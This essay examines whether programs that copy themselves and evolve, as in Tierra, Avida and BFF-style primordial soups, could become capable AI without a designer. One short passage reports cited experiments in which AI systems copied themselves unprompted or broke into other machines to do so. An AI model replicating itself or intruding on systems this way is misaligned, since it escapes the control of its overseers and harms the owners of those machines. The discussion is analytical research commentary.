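# The evolution and co-evolution of software as a route to capable AI

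## What it would mean for software to evolve into AI

Software evolves when a population of programs changes because some programs leave more copies than others. Researchers have built small simulated worlds in which this happens, and engineers use a more controlled version of the process to breed programs for particular jobs. A more speculative idea is that programs that copy themselves, vary and compete could in time become capable learning systems, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities nobody designed. The process might involve co-evolution, in which each of two populations is part of the environment that selects the other. The usual example is computer viruses and the antivirus programs that detect them.

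Samuel Butler speculated about the evolution of machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Farmer and Belin (1990) gave an early version of the idea for software in *Artificial Life*. They expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years, and they considered computer viruses an existing case of something nearly alive. Viruses at the time changed mainly when programmers rewrote them, and random alterations almost always broke them, but Farmer and Belin thought someone would eventually create a virus "with a robust capacity to evolve".

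### Evolution without biology

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too (inheritance). The population will change as long as these conditions hold. According to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, this is the most commonly cited statement of what evolution by natural selection requires.

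Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open. Individuals also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one strain divides faster. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules, which an enzyme copied with occasional mistakes. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. Both the mutant and the original doubled every minute without the chemical, but with it the mutant took 2.0 minutes and the original 4.1.

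The same thing can happen to a program. Imagine one that is 100 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself, one instruction per tick of the computer's clock, into another part of memory, where the copy also starts running. The number 100 in its code sets how many instructions it copies. The copying is slightly unreliable, and one day an error changes the 100 to 90. The last ten instructions happened to be useless, so the shorter copy still works, and it and its descendants reproduce in 90 ticks instead of 100. The programs now differ, the difference affects how fast they multiply, and their copies inherit it. After 9,000 ticks, the original line has had time for 90 doublings and the shorter line for 100, so the shorter line has grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, relative to the original. If it began as one program in a thousand, it is now about as numerous as the original. The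 memory will have filled up long before then, but if new copies overwrite old ones at random, the proportions shift in much the same way.

If the error had changed the 100 to 50, the copies would have been incomplete and useless, and the line would have died out. Even the successful mutant improved only in fitness, meaning the number of surviving copies it leaves compared with its rivals. Tierra, a simulated world that Thomas Ray built around 1990, also started from a single self-copying ancestor.

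Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates inheritance as "retention": later versions of a thing tend to resemble earlier ones, whether or not anything copied itself. By that definition, web browsers evolve, and AI systems will too. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can satisfy the conditions, but regard them as a bare minimum that populations can satisfy to very different degrees. Populations can differ, for instance, in how faithful copying is and in how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. This seems right. Showing that a population of programs meets Lewontin's conditions establishes that it will change, but falls far short of establishing that it will become intelligent.

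### Natural and artificial selection

Darwin introduced his readers to selection through the work of breeders, who choose which pigeons or cattle will have offspring. In artificial selection, a person or a fixed score determines what gets copied, whereas natural selection has no score, and whatever survives and reproduces in its environment becomes more common.

Both kinds exist in software. In a standard evolutionary algorithm, the programmer generates a random population, scores every member on a task, keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Genetic programming applies this procedure, with mutation and recombination, to programs. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to do without the score. They used small neural networks, which are programs made of simple units whose connection strengths determine their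 behaviour. Each network occupied one cell of a 32-cell grid and had to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the pole fell, the network died. At every time step it survived, it had a chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th network, the average jumped to 1,500. Some time after the 300th, a network appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the grid.

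The results on video games show more clearly what happens without a scoring rule that rewards winning. In a version of the tennis game Pong where a network died if it conceded a point, the networks evolved to make the rally endless by keeping the paddle at a spot to which the opponent's fixed program always returned the ball. In Space Invaders, they shot every alien except the last, because clearing the screen would have ended both the game and the network.

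The experimenters still kept some control, though. Schmidgall and Hays wrote the copying routine themselves and decided what counted as death, and when they wanted Pong networks that won points, they made regular scoring a condition of survival. So there is a good deal of room between full human control and none. Boudry and Friederich note that the usual test of domestication in animals is whether humans control their reproduction, and the test carries over to software fairly well. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. They and Boudry disagree about how close today's AI systems are to escaping the breeders' control.

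### Evolution and learning

Evolution changes a population of programs as they are copied, whereas learning changes a single program while it runs. Schmidgall and Hays's pole-balancing networks evolved but did not learn in this sense, because random noise changed the weights only when a network reproduced.

How much this matters for speed can be worked out in a model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Put in terms of weather, a generation is wet with probability p and dry otherwise, and only individuals that prepared for the right weather leave offspring. If a fraction f of a family line prepares for rain, the line grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. Any other line falls behind, in each generation, by an expected

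p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in the logarithm of its size. Suppose four generations in five are wet and most of the population still splits evenly, so that p is 0.8 and f is 0.5. The loss is then about 0.19, which means that a line with the right behaviour gains some 21% per generation on the rest. If one individual in a million starts with that behaviour, its line needs about 72 generations to draw level. If it is one in a trillion, the figure is about 143, and if nobody has it, selection among fixed behaviours never finds it. Learning removes the dependence on a lucky ancestor, because every individual can move its own behaviour towards the right one and, in Lo and Zhao's second case, pass the improvement on. Animals do not hand down what they have learned through their genes. A program can, if it copies its learned weights along with the rest of itself.

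Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single system rather than a population. The system is a neural network, often with billions of weights, and a formula measures how wrong its outputs are. For each weight, the training procedure calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. For example, a network with one weight, w, multiplies its input by w. If the input is 2 and w starts at 1, the output is 2. The correct output is 6, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w raises it to 1.8, which changes the output to 3.6 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. An evolutionary method would instead make several copies of the network with different values of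 w, run them all and discard the worse ones.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing brought evolution and learning together in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game satisfactorily. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write that much. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped the child's mind would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

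Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", which an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed up. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

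Turing wrote that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in some language as well. Selection similarly provides little information, because a program's death doesn't show which of its instructions was at fault. Turing taught a child machine of his own a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

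### The argument in five premises

Turing kept the experimenter. The argument that software could evolve into AI with nobody in that role has five premises:

1. Copying: programs can copy themselves with heritable variation.
2. Robustness: enough of the variants still work.
3. Competition: rivalry between programs drives ability upward and does not merely go round in a cycle.
4. Learning: the abilities that selection favours include the ability to learn.
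5. Computation: the computing power that all this would take is available.

If all five premises hold, capable AI could arise without a designer. People built the computers and may have written the first ancestor, but nobody would have planned the capability. The premises show only that this could happen, and they must all be true of the same population. If one kind of program copies itself well and a different kind learns, the conclusion doesn't follow.

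*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve into successors to humans unless they replicate completely without human help, and that self-improvement does not count as replication. AI systems have since met part of this requirement. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do it, though they add that this is not yet a result of evolution.

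Farmer and Belin saw a lack of robustness as the weakness of the viruses they knew. How much robustness is enough depends on how many copies a program makes. A program that makes a thousand copies can lose 990 of them and still multiply, while one that makes two must not lose more than one on average.

As for competition, a 1994 article in *Wired*, preserved in a collection of predictions at Elon University, claimed that viruses and antivirus programs had been driving each other to become increasingly sophisticated. That would be an arms race, but competitors can also keep changing without improving, much as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, defenders might learn to block one virus, then drop that check to make room for one against a second virus, allowing the first to return.

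The Pong experiment gives a reason to doubt that selection will produce learning, since a network that kept its paddle still outlived all the others. Learning is useful when circumstances change faster than selection can follow. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) makes this point about organisms, whose genes change too slowly to encode every useful response in advance. The small experiments needed encouragingly little computation. Schmidgall and Hays's pole-balancers took about a minute on one ordinary processor core, and their slowest experiment took about a day, but we can't infer from this how much computation a capable general learner would need.

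A document that people copy does not meet the premise about copying. A digital duplicate is normally exact, so it has no variation to pass on. A paper photocopy picks up smudges, which later copies inherit, but the sheet does nothing to get itself copied, and the smudges rarely affect how many copies people make.

A chess program that its author improves year after year looks more promising, but it fails on copying. Each version resembles the last, most versions work, competition with other chess programs raises the standard of play, and the program may even learn from its games. But the author makes every new version, usually with some idea of why the change should help, so the process still depends on the designer that the conclusion is supposed to do without.

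A virus that scrambles its own code fails in a subtler way. *Darwin inside the machines*, a paper on the evolution of malware (hostile software such as viruses), describes programs that change their appearance with each copy but keep exactly the function of their ancestor. The copies work and differ from one another, but the variation is cryptic, meaning that it changes only how the code looks. The competition premise fails because the copies don't differ in what they can do. Appearance can still affect survival, since a copy that the antivirus program fails to recognise will leave more descendants. But the virus scrambles itself afresh each time, so those descendants don't inherit the appearance and are no more likely to escape than any others. The copying premise therefore fails too, because no useful difference is inherited.

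## Programs that copy themselves

Programs that copy themselves can evolve only if they pass their differences on to the copies. In the 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do both. He designed a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Each cell had 29 possible states, and the pattern consisted of a constructor and a tape describing it. The constructor reads the tape as instructions to build a second constructor, then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the offspring. A change to the tape therefore alters the offspring and everything descended from it.

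Von Neumann's pattern could both copy itself and carry out any computation, but a system that can carry out any computation does not necessarily support self-copying. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. They describe a one-dimensional automaton that can run any computation, but in which each computing element halts when it reaches cells that another has marked. The elements cannot pass information to one another, so no working pattern can multiply. Ordinary computers don't have this restriction, since one program can write another into memory.

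Nils Aall Barricelli ran evolution experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) recount and replicate them in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. The world was a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In each generation, a number moved by its own value, so a 5 in cell 10 moved to cell 15. If cell 15 had held a 3 before the move, the 5 also left a copy three cells from where it started, in cell 13. A number alone in the row therefore moved without copying itself. When two numbers landed on the same cell, another rule changed them or erased both.

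Barricelli deliberately made the numbers depend on one another. In *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (1954, translated in 2026), he argued that reproduction, mutation and survival of the fittest were not enough to start a process like biological evolution, and that simple replicators also had to join together. Groups of numbers formed that copied themselves as a unit, exchanged material and repaired damage. Parasites also appeared, which could multiply only beside a host. In a later experiment, two groups competing for the same place played a small board game using strategies encoded in their own numbers, and the winner reproduced. Their play improved over the generations.

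Victor Vyssotsky invented Darwin, a Bell Labs game from August 1961, and Douglas McIlroy wrote its umpire, a program that let the players' programs take turns in a shared stretch of memory. The players' programs tried to destroy one another and spread by copying themselves, as programs do in the later game Core War. After a couple of weeks Robert Morris produced a program that nobody could beat, and play stopped. Despite the game's name, its programs did not evolve on their own, because the players supplied all the variation.

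### Tierra

Ray wanted variation to arise without a programmer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he describes running Tierra on a simulated computer, so that its programs could not spread to real machines, and giving it an instruction set that tolerates mutation better than ordinary machine code.

He wrote the ancestor by hand. It is 80 instructions long, and 48 of them only form markers. To reproduce, the program searches for the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a free block of memory of that length and calls its copying routine, which fills the block one instruction at a time. A final command makes the new program independent. The cycle takes a little over 800 steps.

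Memory serves as living space, usually with room for 60,000 instructions. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but any program can read or run the code there. Processor time serves as energy, and the simulator gives each program a short turn. The simulator introduces errors by flipping a random bit in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

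Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so older ones tend to be removed first. A program that generates errors moves up the queue and is usually removed sooner. The ancestor's descendants fill the memory after about 400,000 instructions, when there are about 375 of them.

A single flipped bit can create a parasite. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the search for the end stops too early, and the program measures its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring gets only those instructions, which don't include the copying routine, so it can't copy itself alone. But it can search neighbouring programs for a copying routine and run the one it finds. Because it is short, it multiplies faster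 than its hosts until hosts become scarce. Most parasites then have no copying routine within reach and die off, and the hosts recover.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite then got around the resistance. Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite keeps control and replaces the parasite's stored location and length with its own, so the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Programs then appeared that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that intercepted control as it passed between those neighbours.

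Ray designed none of this. Tierra clearly satisfies the copying premise, at least in a simulated world with a hand-written ancestor, but the abilities that evolved were all ways of getting copied. According to the *University of Delaware Messenger*, the smallest program to emerge had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that Avida's programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but can also gain extra processor time by performing tasks that the researchers choose. Selection is therefore partly natural and partly artificial.

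Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to find out how a complicated ability can evolve. The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to fetch, store and output the bits. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The self-copying program that evolution started from had 50, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

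The main experiment rewarded programs for performing any of nine functions. The easiest doubled the rate at which a program received processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Fifty populations of 3,600 programs each ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the ancestor, and 23 of them evolved EQU. In another fifty populations, where only EQU was rewarded, none evolved it, although they produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No single simpler function was essential, however. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of them at a time, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

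The researchers traced the genetic changes in one successful population. EQU appeared at the 111th change in the winning line. It depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The 110th change had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried that damaged version. But when the researchers reversed the damage in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU.

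Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer for biology, but it creates a difficulty for the idea that AI could evolve without a designer, because people chose which intermediate abilities to reward. Without that choice, the environment would have to reward a similar series of steps by chance.

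### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes. Its main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are commands, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form a loop. Code and data share memory, so a running program can overwrite itself.

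In each round, the simulator pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one 128-byte program, then cuts it in half and returns the halves to the population. The simulator itself never scores or copies programs. A replicator is a program that, when it runs first in a pair, copies itself over its partner.

The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how unpredictable the bytes were based on their frequencies alone, then subtracting the compressed size of the whole population, both in bits per byte. Random bytes score about 8 on each measure, so the difference is near zero. If copies of one program with 64 different bytes fill the population, the first measure is still 6, but the compressed size is close to zero, so the difference rises to nearly 6. The researchers also gave every byte an invisible label that was copied along with it. There were about 8 million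 distinct labels at the start. The number drifted down to about 3 million without a takeover, but collapsed during one as a few labels spread everywhere. By tracing those labels back, the researchers could find the program in which the first replicator had formed.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, because programs already create variation by overwriting parts of one another. Chance arrangements of the starting bytes explain few of the takeovers. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the researchers planted a working replicator at the start.

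Replicators also arose in versions of the language Forth and in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080, so the result doesn't depend on a language invented for the purpose. They never appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes, and a modified version of the language reduced this to 25. Both spread quickly once inserted. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random string would match about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Other replicators may exist, but length is the most likely explanation for why none appeared.

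Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and modify one another. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, doubt that interaction is an especially good way to find replicators. They tested for replicators directly by running a program against random partners over five successive copyings and checking how many bytes survived. This let them count replicators that appeared and died out without taking over. They then compared the interacting population with simple random sampling.

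| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Interacting population | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so a copy lands in the right place. Sampling whole programs afresh changes far more bytes than an interaction does, but random mutation that drew on the best of these mixtures and altered only one byte in 200 at a time still needed only 1.9 million programs. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that combined pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

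So finding a replicator seems to depend mostly on how common replicators are among random programs, while interaction lets one spread. This makes the 2024 result less mysterious, but I see no reason for it to weaken the copying premise. If anything, replicators are easier to find than the earlier paper implied, provided the language has short replicators.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-replicating programs could also evolve the ability to calculate. The experiment started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, and the simulator regularly tested whether each program could compute it. A correct answer raised the program's chance of interacting with a neighbour from 30% to as much as 100%. It did not copy the program, so replicators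 would still overwrite a program that could calculate but not copy itself.

The programs evolved both to copy themselves and to solve polynomials, but at first the two abilities conflicted. The first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic. They also withstood mutation better. They eventually replaced the earlier replicators even without the polynomial tests, but the tests made this happen much faster.

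The programs solved more of the harder polynomials when the researchers supplied an exact copying mechanism than when the programs had to evolve their own. An evolved mechanism takes up space and introduces errors, so it is a handicap when the main goal is capable programs.

### Whether the evolution levels off

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms without leveling off. No finite experiment can establish that evolution is open-ended, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. One approach is to count new forms. In one Tierra run of 2.56 billion instructions, Ray recorded 1,180 different program lengths, 367 of which reached populations of at least five. But copying errors produce new forms whether or not they are useful.

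Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed a stricter test in the 1990s. Each type of program has a counter that grows for as long as the type persists. The researchers also run a shadow population with the same birth and death rates, in which programs reproduce and die at random. If a type's counter rises well above any in the shadow population, the type has probably lasted because of selection. If such types keep arising and the rate doesn't fall, the system passes this part of the test. Continued novelty doesn't show that the programs are becoming more complex, which needs a separate measure, such as the number of tasks they can perform.

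Ray's own long runs of Tierra suggest that its evolution was not open-ended, although he called it that. In runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions and stayed in that range, though particular lengths kept replacing one another. In one run that favoured long programs, lengths passed 23,000 instructions, but a longer program is not necessarily more capable.

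The other systems have limits too. Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli's worlds did not show open-ended evolution when the same rules applied everywhere. The Avida experiment did not reward any function more complex than EQU, and the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced could perform all nine functions well before the end. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw better replicators displace earlier ones several times on the Z80, but they describe improvements only in copying. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge a limit on the complexity of the solutions in their system.

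Running time is probably not the whole explanation. At the million instructions a minute that Ray reports, Tierra's longest run took about two days. One of the Forth experiments in *Computational Life* executed a similar number of instructions every second, yet its replicators stayed broadly similar as they changed over time.

A better explanation is that these worlds contain too little to adapt to. Nothing in Tierra's environment rewards arithmetic, for example, and the only complications come from other programs. Barricelli's experiments fit this explanation, since evolution lasted longer when he applied different rules in different patches of the world.

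Variety also matters because it can supply intermediate steps. The evidence for this is stronger, because the researchers ran controls. Lenski and colleagues got no EQU at all without rewards for simpler functions. Cicala and colleagues gave each polynomial a separate population, 32 times the size of one of the original grids, but these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. The connected grids did much better when about one interaction in twenty drew a partner from the whole population, which let solutions to easier polynomials serve as starting points for harder ones. With no exchange, the grids solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials, and too much exchange also made them do worse.

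Cicala and colleagues attribute their remaining ceiling partly to the 32-byte limit and partly to programs having no way to solve a task together. The second explanation resembles Barricelli's view that replicators must combine into larger units. It is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that adding cooperation to one of these systems removes the ceiling.

Allowing longer programs creates a different problem, because each extra instruction is another chance for a copying error. At Ray's rate of one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, about 92% to 97% of copies of an 80-instruction program have no errors, compared with 25% to 57% for a 1,400-instruction program. Two of Ray's communities died out shortly after their most common program lengths rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400. He suspected that the genomes had "melted" because he had left the mutation rate unchanged.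 Longer programs need either more accurate copying or code that still works despite copying errors.

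## How programs can change without breaking

The mutational robustness of a program is the number of possible single changes that leave it working, divided by the number of all possible single changes. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, measured it in Avida by trying every change. If a program has ℓ instructions and its language has D different ones, each of the ℓ positions could hold any of D − 1 others, so there are (D − 1)ℓ variants. If N of them copy themselves at least as well as the original, the robustness is

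r = N / ((D − 1)ℓ)

A 20-instruction program in a language of 28 instructions has 540 variants that differ from it by one substituted instruction. Robustness is the fraction of such variants that still work. The hand-written ancestor in these experiments had a robustness of only 0.005. At that level, two or three of the 540 would work.

Low robustness is especially harmful when several changes happen at once. If k changes act independently, a program with robustness r still works with probability rᵏ. For five changes, that probability is about one in 410 when robustness is 0.3 and about one in 320 billion when it is 0.005.

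Programs can change one instruction at a time. If only the working descendants survive, five harmless changes take about 5/r attempts, where r is robustness, the chance that a change is harmless. That is about 17 attempts at a robustness of 0.3 and 1,000 at 0.005, which a fast-copying program could manage. It takes far more attempts when the intermediate versions don't work, for example when two instructions have to change together. Robustness keeps a line of programs alive as it changes, but the harmless changes aren't necessarily useful.

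Ordinary software is quite robust to random changes in its code. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly changed 22 programs, including the search tool grep and the compression tool bzip2. Each change copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or machine instructions in code that the program's tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test.

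Poor tests might explain this, but probably only in part. Four small sorting programs averaged 26.7% even though their tests exercised every line. Schulte and colleagues inspected 35 harmless variants of one sorting program by hand, and all still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten handled internal values differently without affecting the result, and most of the others did redundant work or checks.

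Some harmless changes were even useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each, without using the tests that would reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug.

### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958, R. M. Friedberg described an early attempt to obtain programs through random changes. His machine generated 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Whenever a program succeeded, each of its instructions became more likely to appear at the same position in later programs. The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but according to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

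Minsky attributed part of the failure to what he called the mesa phenomenon. In a hard problem, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the search space resembles a landscape of flat-topped hills. On the flat parts, a machine that changes one instruction at a time gets no information about which direction to search.

He thought the deeper problem was how to assign credit. A program works because groups of instructions work together, but Friedberg's machine rewarded instructions one by one. An instruction that helped in one program could be useless in the next, where the instructions around it were different.

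In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North reported changes to the design and concluded that grading individual instructions could help. Minsky disagreed, because even with the changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine did slightly worse than chance. He suspected that the changes had helped only by making the search more random. This objection is hard to answer, since a learning method should at least beat guessing. Friedberg and colleagues had more success when they divided a problem into parts and tackled them in order of difficulty, much as the Avida researchers later rewarded simpler functions as steps toward EQU.

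Friedberg's machine failed, but it was not quite a test of evolution, because it kept a record of successful individual instructions. An evolving population copies successful programs whole, so instructions that work well together stay together.

### Why machine code is brittle

Ray compared ordinary machine code with the genetic code before he designed Tierra's language. A processor instruction typically takes 16 to 32 bits, which allows tens of thousands to billions of patterns (Ray 1995, *The Genetic Language*). Most of these patterns exist because instructions contain numbers, such as a value to add or an address to jump to.

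Suppose an instruction makes the processor jump to address 40. Flipping one bit can turn 40 into 104, which may be in the middle of an unrelated routine. Inserting an instruction at address 10 also breaks the jump, because the code that used to start at 40 now starts at 41. On the x86 processors found in most personal computers, instructions also vary in length and have no end marker, as Sperl (2010) points out in *Taking the redpill*. A mutation that changes the length of one instruction can therefore change how the processor reads the ones after it.

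Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, one for each pattern of five bits, so every pattern is a valid instruction. An impossible operation does nothing instead of crashing the system. Jumps use patterns instead of addresses. A jump followed by 1100 goes to the nearest 0011, so inserting an instruction in between doesn't break the jump.

Avida also separates instructions from their arguments. In Tierra, "add one to register A" is a single instruction, while Avida has a general "add one" instruction followed by a marker that selects the register. A mutation in the marker changes which register is incremented, but the instruction remains valid.

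Ray admitted that Tierra's success had not shown which of these features mattered, since he had tested only one language. Ofria and colleagues compared several languages within Avida. One was a version of redcode, the language of Core War, in which each instruction carries its own addresses. Over 99.7% of changes to working code in this language were harmful, and after the first 70 generations none of 100 populations produced a beneficial mutation. Populations using Avida's own language without its pattern markers also adapted poorly and rarely changed length. This is evidence that the markers help, although removing them also meant changing other instructions and the ancestor.

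According to *Darwin inside the machines*, languages designed for evolution tolerate between several percent and tens of percent of mutations, while x86 code tolerates fractions of a percent. Yet Schulte and colleagues found that 39.6% of changes to Intel assembly code, the text form of machine instructions, were harmless. The findings are compatible because the kinds of changes were different. Schulte and colleagues moved complete, valid instructions around, and the assembler then recalculated the jump addresses from labels in the text, which serve much the same purpose as Tierra's patterns. Their programs also had to pass tests rather than copy themselves.

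How brittle ordinary code is depends heavily on how it changes. A program that rearranged its own instructions could withstand change much better than one subject to random bit flips, but it would need a routine to do the rearranging, and that routine would also have to survive the changes.

### Selection against variation

Sperl ran self-copying Windows programs that introduced their own copying errors. Each program used a more robust language, which it translated into x86 instructions. After several hundred generations, all the files were identical because a mutation had disabled the instruction that flipped bits, and the unchanging copies had taken over.

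In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested 15 fixed mutation rates in Avida. Over about 15,000 generations, populations reached the highest fitness at roughly 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the researchers let the rate evolve, it fell orders of magnitude lower, even in populations that started above the best rate. They then had programs with the best rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations.

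The harm from mutations comes before the benefits. If half of all mutations were harmful, a program averaging 4.6 mutations per copy would produce an undamaged copy only about one time in ten. A rival that copied itself perfectly would immediately gain a huge advantage, while the benefit of a rare improvement might be hundreds of generations away. Clune and colleagues confirmed that this delay matters in a simplified world. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when improvements were easy to reach, but fell far below it when programs had to pass through several less fit forms first.

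Selection can also remove flexibility without lowering the mutation rate. In Ofria and colleagues' standard language, the ancestor program measured its own length by searching for its end. Many descendants instead found the position where their copying loop started and doubled it, which happened to give the right length. This shortcut took fewer instructions, so it spread, but a program that used it could no longer easily grow or shrink. Only 18% of the populations kept a flexible method.

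If programs cannot turn mutation off, selection may favour those that tolerate it. *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004) describes programs under high mutation rates that evolved to make their instructions as independent of one another as possible, which often slowed their copying. The mutations in Tierra came from the simulator, so its programs could not stop them. Ordinary computers copy files exactly, so software on them would need some lasting source of errors, and selection would tend to remove any source that the programs controlled.

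### Genetic programming

In genetic programming, the breeder's software makes the changes, and the programs have no control over whether they vary. John Koza gave the method its best-known form in *Genetic Programming* (1992), which represents programs as trees. For example, (x × x) + 3 has a plus sign at the top, with one branch for x × x and another for 3. Mutation replaces a branch with a random new one, and crossover swaps branches between two programs.

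Suppose the goal is a program that computes x² + x + 1, and the score is the total error at x = 0, 1 and 2, where the correct answers are 1, 3 and 7. The parents are (x × x) + 3 and (x + 1) × 2. The first gives 3, 4 and 7, and the second gives 2, 4 and 6, so each has a total error of 3. Crossover swaps the 3 in the first parent with the (x + 1) in the second. One child is (x × x) + (x + 1), which has a total error of 0. The other is 3 × 2, which always gives 6 and has a total error of 9. Selection keeps the first child and discards the second.

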